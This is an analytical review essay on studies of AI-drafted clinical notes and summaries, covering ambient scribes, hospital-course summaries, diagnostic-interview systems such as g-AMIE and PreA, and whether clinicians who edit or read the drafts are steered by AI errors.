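A study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* suggests that many AI drafts are poor, which gives reviewers more to correct. Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the Veterans Health Administration gave recordings of five simulated primary care visits to 11 scribe tools and 18 human note-takers, who included physicians, pharmacists and nurses. Thirty raters scored the notes for accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities without knowing who or what had written them. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), the human notes scored higher on all five visits. Epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) puts the largest gap at 23 points on a 50-point scale.

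The recordings were harder to take notes from than a quiet consultation. NEJM Clinician reports that two of the visits had accented speakers, one had a noisy background, and in one both the patient and the clinician wore masks. The human note-takers also worked from the recordings, so they had not met the patients. But they were probably less rushed than a doctor between appointments, which would have improved their notes.

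Studies of real visits find smaller differences. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, raters compared 18 pairs of notes on the same appointments and gave the AI drafts an average of 37.1 out of 40 and the clinicians' notes 34.6. The AI drafts scored higher for thoroughness and organisation but slightly lower for accuracy. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison of AI with human scribes, who also draft notes for doctors to sign, across 710 emergency visits. Note quality was similar for adults but lower with AI for children. Doctors typed more of the note themselves when they had an AI draft than when they had a human scribe's, so they seem to have been less willing to leave the AI drafts unchanged.

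All three studies rated note quality but did not test whether reviewers catch errors. The pattern in the 18 pairs, good organisation with a few more errors, would make review harder because a well-organised draft gives the reader less reason to suspect mistakes. O'Kane and colleagues found the same pattern more widely, with AI notes scoring better for organisation and readability than for accuracy.

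The main reason for confidence in review is an older finding about notes produced by speech recognition. Human review cut the share of these notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%, according to O'Kane and colleagues. But a doctor who dictates a note has already composed it, and can check the text against what they meant to say. A misheard word also tends to make a sentence read oddly, whereas a language model's mistake usually fits the sentence around it.

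Mishearing accounts for only some of the errors in an ambient scribe's draft. According to Zhou's study of stigmatising language, Anderson and colleagues found an average of 13.9 transcription errors per note in simulated visits, and 19.5% of these, or between two and three per note, ended up in the note. The reviewer also has to catch whatever the model left out, misplaced or made up while summarising, and the success of review in dictated notes is little guide to how often reviewers catch these errors.

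### Writing as part of thinking

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro argue that writing a note is part of a doctor's reasoning. If so, even a perfectly accurate draft could affect the doctor's judgment by removing the need to write. If the doctor of the woman with tuberculosis had typed out that the patient took infliximab and had been coughing for two months, the doctor might have connected the drug with the infection. A doctor who reads both facts in a finished note can make the same connection, but may have less reason to look for it.

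The evidence that doctors reason worse when they stop writing notes is weak. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite Y-KNOT, a project that used AI to draft clinical documents. Experts liked most of the drafts but judged that about one in six pre-anaesthesia assessments would have a negative effect on clinical decisions. This was the experts' opinion of the drafts, and it could reflect ordinary errors in them rather than any change in how doctors reason.

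Cresswell and colleagues' interviews offer a little support. The scribe's output was sometimes generic, and clinicians found that it could be less helpful for recalling the context of a visit. Clinicians use their notes partly to remember what they were thinking, and wording that isn't their own may be a poor reminder.

The usual reply is that a doctor who isn't typing can pay more attention to the patient. Cresswell and colleagues found that automated note-taking often improved the interaction, and clinicians in several studies covered by O'Kane and colleagues said the same. That attention could matter as much to a diagnosis as writing the note does. In the Basel experiment, students who asked what the chest pain felt like were more likely to avoid the wrong diagnosis they had heard, and a doctor looking at a keyboard may not ask. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro add that burnout and overload also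 cause errors, so a fair test of scribes has to count the errors that scribes prevent.

The comparison also depends on how doctors wrote notes before they used scribes. The residents in Oregon's intensive care unit already composed very little of their progress notes, so a scribe would have replaced little of their own writing. The argument is stronger for a family doctor who used to write a fresh account of each visit.

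The reply also has limits. Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite a survey in which a meaningful proportion of patients said they might withhold sensitive information when a device is listening, and a more attentive doctor can't recover what patients choose not to mention. Employers may also fill the time that scribes save. Andrews worries that the expectation of greater efficiency will leave doctors with less protected time to review drafts. The added workload looks small so far. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* cites a multisite study that found about half an extra visit per week.

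### What the randomised trials measured

Randomised trials could test these arguments because they include doctors who work without drafts, which the Baltimore experiment did not. Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned doctors to use one of two scribes, DAX or Nabla, or to write notes as usual. BiotechHunter's *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribe Technologies*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 238 participants and physician workflow as the subject.

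*Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time* (Xi, 2026) reports some improvement in burnout measures with both scribes, DAX and Nabla. On the Mini-Z, a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, doctors with DAX scored 2.83 points better than the control group, and those with Nabla scored 2.69 points better. Only DAX clearly reduced how demanding doctors found their work. The clinicians also said that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally". That is a rating of the drafts and, like the UC Davis figures, depends on what the clinicians noticed.

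Two other trials have similar aims. Afshar and colleagues found that a scribe reduced work exhaustion but did not significantly improve professional fulfilment. Webb and colleagues had 18 emergency physicians use two scribes, DAX and Abridge, in turn, and DAX's notes scored higher for quality (39 against 36.5). They did not look for an effect of having a draft, and their trial could not have shown one because it only compared the two scribes with each other.

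None of these results covers what the doctors diagnosed, which tests they ordered or how they treated their patients. A scribe trial could add such outcomes with little extra work, since the hospital's record system already stores every order and prescription. If doctors with scribes ordered fewer scans, researchers would still need to find out whether the missing scans were necessary. They would also need to separate the influence of the draft's content from the effects of not writing and of being able to focus more on the patient. That would require another group of doctors who use a scribe to record the visit but write their own assessment before they see its draft.

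## AI summaries and the decisions of those who edit or read them

A doctor who edits an ambient scribe's draft was in the room for the visit. A summary of a hospital stay covers several days and many colleagues' notes, so its editor may have seen only part of what it describes. Its later readers, such as the patient's family doctor, may have seen none of it. There is more evidence on editors than on readers, including a study in which the editors didn't know that software had written some of the text.

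### Editing without knowing who wrote the text

In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) studied 100 general medicine admissions to New York University's hospitals. Each had two versions of the *hospital course*, the part of a discharge summary that recounts what happened during the stay. The hospital's clinicians had written one during routine care, and a tool inside Epic, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, wrote the other. Ten residents edited the versions. For each patient, a resident spent ten minutes with the chart and then had three minutes per version, in random order, to make the text complete, concise, cohesive and free of confabulation.

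| Average | AI version | Physicians' version |
|---|---|---|
| Length before editing | 282 words | 226 words |
| Length after editing | 237 words | 207 words |
| Share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Change in meaning | 2.4% | 4.9% |
| Characters added | 197 | 359 |

The share edited is the edit distance divided by the length of the draft or the edited version, whichever is longer. To estimate the change in meaning, the researchers used a language model trained on clinical notes to turn each version into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between the two lists. A figure of 2.4% therefore doesn't mean that 2.4% of the facts changed, and it is not yet clear how large a change must be to matter to a patient.

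Eight senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions in pairs, also without knowing their origin. On a scale from −10 to 10, they rated the AI-based versions 3 points better on completeness but about 1 point worse on confabulation. They saw no difference in confabulation in 64.5% of the 200 comparisons, preferred the physician-based version in 26%, usually by a little, and preferred the AI-based version in 9.5%. Neither version was clearly better across all four qualities combined.

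If the blinding worked, the residents can't have left more of the AI text alone because they trusted a machine. But it may not have worked fully, because the AI versions were all of similar length, while the physicians' versions varied a great deal, and the senior doctors noticed awkward language in the AI text. Readers can often tell whether AI was involved. In a Japanese trial by Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, specialists guessed the origin of discharge summaries and were right about 76% of those that doctors had written unaided and 60% of those that doctors had edited from AI drafts.

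Even with perfect blinding, there would be other explanations for the lighter editing, the simplest being that the AI versions needed less work. The researchers had spent six weeks refining the tool's instructions to meet the same four-part standard that the residents were editing towards, whereas the clinicians had simply written their notes. Even a resident with independent judgment would probably have changed the AI text less.

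Good drafts don't explain the extra confabulations as easily, and Small and colleagues call them the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors. But the senior doctors rated only the edited versions, so it is unclear how many errors were there before the residents edited them. In a hypothetical case where the AI version began with four errors and the physicians' version with two, and residents fixed half of each, the AI version would still have twice as many errors even though the residents had checked both equally well.

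Fluent prose could also have made errors harder to notice, but this experiment can't test this because the two versions differed in content as well as style. The three-minute limit applied to both versions, but it is short for a patient one has never met, and Small and colleagues acknowledge that it may have inflated the number of errors. Many of the AI errors concerned the order of events. The older models couldn't take in a whole chart, so the tool had to summarise its own summaries, a step newer models no longer need.

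### What the same doctors write with and without a draft

The New York study has no record of what its residents would have written themselves, but *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) does have one for its physicians. Six emergency physicians at a hospital in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 past cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases in a new order.

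For five of the six physicians, the edited notes were closer to the draft than to what the same physician had written earlier that session. On a measure of shared wording that runs from 0 to 1, the edited notes averaged 0.83 against the draft and 0.69 against the physician's own note. On a measure of similar meaning, the scores were 0.97 and 0.93, so the physicians' own notes were already not very different in meaning. Drafts are also meant to be reused, and the median time per note fell from 69.5 seconds to 32. The drafts left out the main diagnosis, which the physicians record elsewhere, so the result concerns how they described the visit, not what they diagnosed.

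The drafts contained one confabulation, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five physicians removed it, but the least experienced one left it in. One physician is weak evidence, but an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a similar pattern. They showed 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from an AI product. About 80% of ratings were correct at every level of experience when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, 19.8% were correct among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

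Six of the Seoul drafts also omitted an item. The physicians had left out the same item in 21 of the 36 corresponding handwritten notes, so Song and colleagues reasonably conclude that most of these items weren't important. In the other 15, though, a physician had thought the item worth writing down. A good test of steering would be to check whether that physician added it back when editing the draft.

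Other doctors rated the notes without knowing how they had been produced. Doctors also rated notes blind in Takayama and colleagues' trial, which randomly assigned eye doctors in Kyoto to edit AI drafts or write without them. The two studies' results differ on whether editing improves a draft.

| Average rating | Written without AI | Unedited draft | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: completeness (out of 5) | 4.03 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
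| Song and colleagues: correctness (out of 5) | 4.20 | 4.45 | 4.38 |
| Takayama and colleagues: discharge summaries (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Takayama and colleagues: referral letters (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |

In the Kyoto study, doctors edited weak drafts into the best documents in the trial. In the Seoul study, the drafts were already better than the physicians' own notes, and editing made them slightly less complete and correct, but more concise. The Kyoto result is based on 17 doctors and six invented patients, and a single specialist rated each document. Edited drafts had a statistically clear advantage over unaided writing only for the referral letters. The Seoul raters often disagreed about correctness. Still, both studies are evidence against the idea that edited drafts are generally worse than documents doctors write alone.

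### Looking up facts from a summary

People who only read a summary have less reason to question it than those who must sign it. In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025), eight physicians answered 19 questions about the medical history of each of eight patients with heart failure. They had only the chart for some patients, and both the chart and an AI summary that cited the original notes for others.

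When they had the summary, the physicians answered 69.5% of the questions from it alone. Their accuracy hardly changed (86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without), and the spread of the scores makes a true loss of more than about six percentage points unlikely. The summary didn't save significant time overall. These results are reassuring about looking up facts, at least when a summary is designed around the facts that matter, as these were. The researchers had based them on a list of what doctors need to know about heart failure. They did not ask what the physicians would do for the patient.

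Even a small error in a summary can also matter for treatment. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI chart summaries. Most of the feedback was positive, and the physicians mentioned missing or confusing information more often than invented facts. But one summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowed heart valve, as "severe" when the notes called it "moderate". Doctors usually just monitor moderate stenosis, but severe stenosis can be a reason to replace the valve. Someone who hadn't read the original notes would see nothing odd about the word "severe".

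### Decisions based on AI-written versions of a case

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, asked readers for decisions. They began with 100 case descriptions from medical exam questions and dermatology cases. One copy of GPT-4 played a doctor and questioned a second copy, which played the patient and answered from the case description. GPT-4 then rewrote the patient's answers as a summary.

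Three readers judged each text, and each reader saw a case in only one form: the original, the conversation or the summary. They said whether the patient should manage at home, whether the patient should come in, and whether to provide a test, referral or other medical resource. Readers recommended self-care more often, and visits and resources less often, with the AI-generated versions than with the originals. With the summaries, self-care recommendations rose by more than 30% and resource recommendations fell by about 20%.

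The 36 readers whom the paper calls clinicians were medical students, nearly a third of them in their first two years. No one scored their answers as right or wrong, so the shift towards self-care could in principle have been an improvement.

More seriously, the researchers did not hold the content constant, although the paper's subtitle describes the changes as "non-content". In the paper's example, a 45-year-old man has an itchy rash on his eyebrows and around his nose. The summary omits his age, his sex and the doctor's finding of white scale across his scalp. It attributes the observation of greasy yellow scale to the patient, although the doctor saw it on examination. It also adds that he has no known allergies, although the original doesn't mention allergies. On average, only about 39% of an original's words reappeared in its summary, although the two were similar in length (96 and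 85 words).

Readers may therefore have recommended self-care because the summaries omitted findings that warranted a visit. Gourabathina and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that poor summaries are the cause, because readers recommended self-care slightly more often when a summary shared more words with the original. This is weak evidence, because word overlap can't show whether a summary kept the decisive finding. The comparison is also between different patients, and a mild complaint may be both easy to summarise faithfully and safe to manage at home.

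The students also agreed with each other less when they read summaries than when they read the original cases, whereas in the Boston experiment on replies to patients, drafts made the oncologists agree much more. If the summaries had pushed readers towards one conclusion, people reading the same summary should have agreed more. The lower agreement looks more like the result of readers having too little information and filling the gaps differently.

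The experiment shows that people's decisions can change when AI retells a case, which matters because clinicians will often see only the retelling. It can't separate the effect of missing facts from the effect of framing. Four language models gave similar recommendations on average whichever version they read, so a hospital couldn't have detected the change in people's decisions by testing its summaries on another AI.

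### The Korean pre-anaesthetic assessments

Coiera and Fraile-Navarro cite the Y-KNOT finding that one in six drafts would harm decision-making. The finding comes from *A Bilingual On-Premises AI Agent for Clinical Drafting* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Severance Hospital in Seoul built a small language model that runs on the hospital's own servers and drafts emergency discharge summaries and pre-anaesthetic assessments, which give anaesthetists the background information they need before surgery. Before the launch, two physicians each rated the same 100 pre-anaesthetic drafts, including on whether each draft would improve medical judgment, worsen it or have no effect.

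Of the 200 ratings, 69 (34.5%) were positive, 98 (49%) expected no effect and 33 (16.5%) were negative. The "one in six" is therefore a share of ratings, not of drafts. Between 17 and 33 of the 100 drafts received a negative rating, depending on how often the two physicians objected to the same ones. Only about a third of the ratings on this question were positive, although Coiera and Fraile-Navarro describe most of the drafts as rated positively. The physicians gave the assessments an average of 3.14 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, compared with 3.95 for the emergency summaries.

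The physicians predicted the effect of unedited drafts but did not use them to make decisions, and they did not rate assessments written by anaesthetists for comparison. An anaesthetist might correct a bad draft before relying on it, or miss the problem. Kim and colleagues list effects on decisions and patients as questions for later research.

In their ratings, the physicians expected some of the drafts to make decisions worse, even though the drafts contained no explicit medical judgment. The hospital had excluded the anaesthetist's opinion, advice on medication before surgery and the standard grade of how ill the patient is, because it considered such judgments risky for the software to make. The drafts listed only things like past illnesses, current medicines and test results. Leaving out the assessment may protect reviewers from a ready-made conclusion, but a wrong or incomplete list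 of facts can still lead them to a bad conclusion.

### When the next reader is another AI

Software increasingly reads notes written by software. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* tested two ways this could go wrong, using records of 300 hospital admissions that predate AI drafting. In each test, a language model read an altered record and wrote the hospital course.

The first test added AI summaries of earlier notes until they made up between 5% and 50% of the record. After reading these records, all seven models wrote summaries that matched the physician's own less closely. Adding the same amount of copied human text or standard boilerplate made little difference. The effect was modest. When AI text filled half the record, another model rated the accuracy of the main model's summaries about 0.47 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale than when copied human text filled the same space.

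The content of the added AI summaries must have made the difference, not their wording. When a model rephrased the copied human notes but kept their content, the later summaries were almost the same as with the original wording. The fall in supported claims may mostly reflect the inclusion of unimportant details. The researchers checked claims against the physician's summary, not the whole chart, so an unsupported claim may be true but something the physician thought not worth mentioning.

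The second test is closer to diagnostic momentum. The researchers chose a diagnosis absent from the record and had a model add it to one passage as an unconfirmed possibility. The main model included the added diagnosis in its summary in 24.6% of cases when that diagnosis often accompanies the patient's illness and in 16.1% when it does not, a difference that could be due to chance. For five other models, the figures ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%.

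However, no model turned the tentative diagnosis into a confirmed one in more than 0.6% of cases. This is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, at least over a single round of summarizing. The researchers did not pass the summaries on to a second and third model, and they tested open-weight models rather than the strongest commercial ones.

Standard scores of overall summary quality didn't detect the added diagnoses. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases thought only 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported by the record, so the test partly measured how models handle reasonable suggestions. Seven of those 14 had reached the later summary, and the clinician expected five of the seven to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The researchers had picked the 24 cases so that half showed the effect, so seven in 14 is not an estimate of how often the effect occurs.

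The two models that summarised the original records most accurately also passed on the most added diagnoses. Every model had instructions to keep the notes' hedges unchanged, and a model that follows them will repeat a "possible" diagnosis whether or not it is well founded. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily leave out an unsupported diagnosis once a reviewer has signed the note that contains it.

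## Doctors who work from an AI's interview with the patient

Some AI systems now interview patients and give the doctor the first written account of the illness, whereas even a poor hospital summary starts from notes by people who saw the patient. The doctor then depends on the software both to choose the questions and to word the answers. Two trials of this arrangement seem to conflict. In the first, doctors edited the AI's notes and approved nearly all of its messages to patients, but their edits seldom improved the diagnosis. In the second, specialists read the AI's report and then wrote their own notes, which a computer analysis could not distinguish from notes they wrote without a report.

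### An AI interview under a doctor's oversight

Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested g-AMIE, a Google research system that interviews patients by text chat. It is not allowed to give the patient a diagnosis or a plan; a doctor does that. It takes a history, lists possible diagnoses, asks questions to tell them apart, and then gives the patient a summary to correct. A second AI component checks each message for medical advice before the patient sees it.

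The system then writes a SOAP note and a message to the patient. It writes the section on what the patient reported first and bases the assessment partly on it, so an omission there can change the diagnosis. In one case, the system left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and, as a result, rated an inflamed gallbladder less likely.

The overseeing doctor reviews the transcript, note and message side by side on a single screen. The doctor can edit everything except the transcript, then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. All ten doctors who helped design the screen wanted easy access to the transcript. With the transcript, the overseer can check the note against the patient's own words, which users of ambient scribes often have to do from memory.

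Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. Each scenario ran three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a doctor early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers were not allowed to give advice, and they wrote their own notes and messages. Twenty doctors with more experience then oversaw the cases without knowing who had done the interview. They were told to act as if they were responsible for the patient. A separate group of doctors rated the results.

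| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of listed warning signs the interviewer asked about | 64.2% | 51.7% | 40.0% |
| First-listed diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80% |
| Edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20% |
| Raters called overall quality after review poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

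The table's comparison between AI and clinicians is unfair. Doctors normally talk to patients in person and discuss possible diagnoses as they go, and nobody had trained the human interviewers to do otherwise. Google also scored the first-listed diagnoses with one of its own Gemini models, the same one g-AMIE runs on. However, human raters also judged g-AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses to be better.

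### Deference or deserved agreement?

The AI's first-listed diagnosis was correct in 49 of the 60 scenarios, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on its list in 55. An overseer who judged every case independently and well would therefore also have accepted most of the messages, so the 93.3% acceptance rate does not by itself show that overseers deferred to the AI. To tell deference from justified agreement, the trial would have needed deliberately wrong notes, like the planted errors in the Baltimore study of replies to patients, but it had none.

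The AI's first-listed diagnosis was wrong in 11 scenarios, but the overseers held back only four of its messages in total. At the first decision, they must therefore have accepted at least seven messages in cases where that diagnosis was wrong. These acceptances may not all have been mistakes, because the overseers could edit a message before sending it. A message can also be sound when its leading diagnosis is wrong, for example if it sends the patient for a scan that will reveal the right one. Vedadi and colleagues don't report what the overseers did in those 11 cases, which would be the trial's most useful evidence on steering.

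The overseers accepted the same share of messages from nurse practitioners and physician assistants as from the AI, although the clinicians' first-listed diagnosis was wrong twice as often (in 22 scenarios). By the same arithmetic, at least 18 of those 22 messages went out. So acceptance was only loosely related to accuracy. Trust in a machine probably doesn't explain why the overseers accepted wrong diagnoses, since they didn't know which notes came from the AI. They may have guessed in some cases, because the AI's notes were much longer.

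The screen's design may also have raised the acceptance rate. Overseers could only send the message or request another consultation. Some said in interviews afterwards that they wanted other options, such as ringing the patient or ordering a test first. A doctor with a small doubt might have sent the message because another consultation seemed excessive.

### What the overseers' edits did

The overseers thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed a clinically relevant change. But when the raters compared the AI's diagnoses before and after editing in 60 scenarios, they found that the edits had improved four diagnoses, worsened 13 and left 43 about as good as before.

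In the trial, the evidence that edits rarely helped is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. If an edit were equally likely to help or hurt, a split at least as uneven as 13 to four would occur about 5% of the time. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest regression towards the mean as a possible explanation for the lower scores. Ratings are partly luck, so a note that scores unusually well the first time will tend to score lower the second time, even if nobody has changed anything important. The AI's diagnoses scored well at first, so they had more room to fall than to rise. The human interviewers' diagnoses started lower, and edits improved them more often.

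The raters may also have valued different things from the overseers. Many edits shortened the AI's notes, often by deleting its reasons for each diagnosis. An overseer might see this as tidying up, while a rater might think it weakened the assessment. Overseers said in interviews that they were writing for several readers, including the patient, other clinicians and the billing office. They had not been told which of these readers mattered most.

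In 43.3% of the AI's cases, the raters judged that the overseer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. This figure seems to include messages that the raters would have sent unchanged as well as those that needed a different correction, so it isn't the share of errors that the overseers missed.

In one published case, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she said her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding. g-AMIE's draft proposed a drug to reduce acid and an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach with a camera. The overseer added a warning to go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned, which is important advice for someone who may have a bleeding ulcer.

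But the woman had also said that she took ibuprofen for headaches, and ibuprofen can cause ulcers and make them bleed. The draft message told her to avoid spicy food, large meals and alcohol, but neither it nor the overseer's addition told her to stop the ibuprofen. When a nurse practitioner or physician assistant interviewed the same character, the plan included avoiding that type of painkiller. The overseer could have caught the omission, because the ibuprofen was in the transcript on their screen, but nothing in the draft pointed to it.

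### Whether a doctor's edits make care safer

The g-AMIE result suggests that a doctor's edits may not make a draft safer, at least when the AI is better at the task than the doctor. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in which the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors make a stronger claim. They argue that once AI alone is reliably better than doctors alone, doctors' corrections will probably make the results worse.

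The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding a person to check the AI improved results when people were better than the AI and worsened them when the AI was better. The essay attributes the worse results partly to *algorithm aversion*, people's tendency to override a machine's advice even when they know it is more accurate. That explanation doesn't fit the g-AMIE trial well, because the overseers did not know which notes came from a machine. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations, and two of its authors have financial interests in AI companies.

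Edits that lower average quality could also still make care safer. Reviewers are there partly to stop rare, potentially fatal mistakes, and a trial with 60 scenarios may contain very few of those. If edits made 13 assessments slightly worse but prevented one missed emergency, most patients would probably accept the trade. According to Vedadi and colleagues, the overseers consistently corrected the AI's confabulations, and their edits improved its advice on follow-up but made its choice of tests worse. A hospital could ask overseers to concentrate on the parts of the note that their edits improve, but it would first need to find out which parts those are for its own software and staff.

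### Specialists who read a report and write their own note

In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot built on a small OpenAI model, with real patients at two hospitals in western China. Many patients there see a specialist without a referral, so the specialist starts with almost no information. PreA interviews the patient on a phone for about three and a half minutes, then writes a report with the history, one to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, and suggested tests and treatments.

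The trial randomly assigned patients to use PreA alone, to use it with help from staff, or not to use it. The analysis included 2,069 patients, about 690 in each group, and 111 specialists in 24 fields. Specialists read PreA's report on the patient's phone just before the consultation, for an average of 15 seconds. The researchers displayed the report on the phone so that nobody could copy it into the medical record. For patients who hadn't used PreA, the specialist saw only their age and sex.

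Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes when patients had used PreA without staff help and 4.41 minutes when they had not used it, a reduction of 28.7%. Specialists' ratings of how well the report helped to coordinate care rose from 1.73 to 3.69 out of 5, and patients' ratings of how easy it was to communicate rose from 3.44 to 3.99. Results were similar whether or not staff helped the patient.

Tao and colleagues had also planned to check whether the specialists were adopting the AI's conclusions, a worry they took from the Boston study of oncologists' replies. They randomly sampled 576 notes on patients who had used PreA and 300 on patients who had not. They trained a program on two-thirds of the notes to classify them by group, then tested it on the rest. If the reports had changed the notes in some consistent way, the program should have been able to tell the two groups apart.

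The program's F1 score was 0.57. F1 combines the share of PreA notes the program finds with how often it is right when it labels a note as PreA.

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of PreA notes the program labels correctly, FP is the number of other notes it wrongly labels as PreA, and FN is the number of PreA notes it misses. A perfect program scores 1. Tossing a coin for each of the 876 notes would correctly label about 288 of the PreA notes, miss the other 288, and wrongly label 150 of the rest as PreA, for a score of 576 / (576 + 150 + 288), or 0.57. The program therefore did no better than a coin toss. The p-value of 0.81 likewise means that its score is well within what chance would produce.

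Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption of LLM-generated content". It is good evidence that the specialists didn't reproduce the AI's reports in their notes. If they had routinely done so, the notes would probably have been longer and more uniform, which a program of this kind detects easily. But the study's design already made copying difficult, so the result is stronger evidence about the text of the notes than about the judgments behind them.

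### What an average can hide

A program that looks for a general difference between two groups of notes can miss individual cases in which a specialist adopted the AI's diagnosis. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of PreA's reports suggested a wrong diagnosis and that specialists adopted half of those. About 14 of the 576 patients would then have a wrong diagnosis from the AI in their notes, but only about five of those notes would be in the third used for testing. No program could detect a group difference from five notes, especially when the notes come from 24 fields of medicine that already differ greatly.

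Specialists might often adopt PreA's suggestions without changing the overall mix of diagnoses. The mix would stay the same if, for example, PreA's suggestion led one specialist from asthma to heart failure and another from heart failure to asthma. The researchers also compared notes by section, but for diagnoses, tests and treatments they compared only how many each note listed. That number doesn't change when a specialist replaces the right diagnosis with a wrong one.

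The same specialists saw patients from all three groups, which could also have hidden an effect. About two-thirds of their trial patients came with a report. If reading the reports led a specialist to consider a certain diagnosis or order a certain test more often, the habit could have carried over to patients who came without a report, and the two sets of notes would have looked more alike.

Other results from the trial suggest that the reports did influence specialists. At the end of their shifts, 72 of the 111 said PreA was useful for their decisions, and 63 of them named its suggested diagnoses among its most valuable features. The shorter consultations could mean that patients arrived better prepared, or that specialists skipped questions that might have pointed to another diagnosis, as many of the misled students in Basel did.

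A later comparison found that the specialist's diagnosis agreed with PreA's in 66.7% of cases. The two clearly disagreed in no more than 5.7%, and in most of the remaining cases the specialist had not recorded a diagnosis. Where the two could be compared, they agreed at least 92% of the time. The definition of agreement was generous, since the specialist's diagnosis only had to be an accepted alternative. As with g-AMIE, high agreement could mean that the AI was good, that the specialists followed it, or both.

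In a commentary on the trial, *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) cautions that failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than measuring directly how often specialists adopted, changed or rejected the AI's diagnoses. Basu also notes that the trial did not compare diagnoses with a reference standard or count harm to patients. The trial therefore could not have shown which notes were better, even if they had clearly differed.

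A small change to the design would have come closer to measuring steering. All the patients could have used PreA, with the specialist seeing the report for only a random half of them. The researchers could then have compared how often the specialist agreed with the AI with and without seeing its report. If agreement was 92% with the report and 75% without it, the report would have changed the specialist's diagnosis in a substantial minority of cases, and the researchers could have checked whether those changes were improvements.

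### Editing a draft or writing after reading one

Doctors may judge more independently if they read an AI's account and then write their own than if they edit the AI's text. The two trials suggest this hypothesis, but neither tested it. A wrong diagnosis in an AI's draft stays in the note unless the doctor removes it, whereas a doctor working from a report would have to write the error in. Writing may also make doctors work out what they think, if Coiera and Fraile-Navarro are right about its role in reasoning.

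Comparing the trials supports this only weakly, because so much else differed between them. PreA's specialists met their patients and could examine them, while g-AMIE's overseers knew theirs only from a transcript. That alone could make the specialists more independent, whoever wrote the note. The trials also measured different things, one whether edits improved a diagnosis and the other whether notes differed on average. The overseers may have been just as independent as the specialists but had little to correct.

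Older evidence also suggests that writing their own notes only partly protects doctors from being misled. The doctors and students in Basel had no draft to edit and reached their own conclusions, but a single wrong suggestion misled many of them. The emergency doctors who read "heart failure" in a triage note were free to write whatever they liked, but they still tested fewer patients for a clot. Doctors who write their own notes after reading the AI's interview may therefore avoid its wording more reliably than they avoid being influenced by its diagnosis.

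A study at a Boston primary care clinic gives a further hint that reading alone has an effect. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients with urgent but not emergency complaints chat with a later version of AMIE up to five days before their appointments. The clinician could then read the transcript, a summary and the AI's list of possible diagnoses, but not its plan. Clinicians who had been able to read the material returned 44 surveys. In 57% of these, they said that it had probably or definitely changed what they did in the visit, and in 18% they said that it had not. The change may often have been harmless or useful, since clinicians described spending less time collecting information and more time checking it and advising the patient. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the diagnoses would have differed without the AI. The doctors who supervised the chats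 warned of anchoring.

The same study shows how steering could make an AI look more accurate than it is. The AI's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to a panel that reviewed the charts eight weeks later without seeing the AI's output. But in 52 of the 98 cases no test had confirmed the diagnosis, so the panel largely depended on the judgment of clinicians who might have read the AI's list. If a clinician took a diagnosis from the list and wrote it in the chart, the AI would be counted as correct. Accuracy was somewhat higher in the cases without a confirming test than in those with one. Steering could explain this difference, but it could also be that the cases without a confirming test were easier.

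To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would give doctors the same AI interviews and randomly assign them to edit the AI's note, read it and then write their own, or work from the transcript alone. Some of the notes would have to contain deliberate errors. A fourth group could use commit-first review, in which doctors give their judgment before seeing the AI's account.

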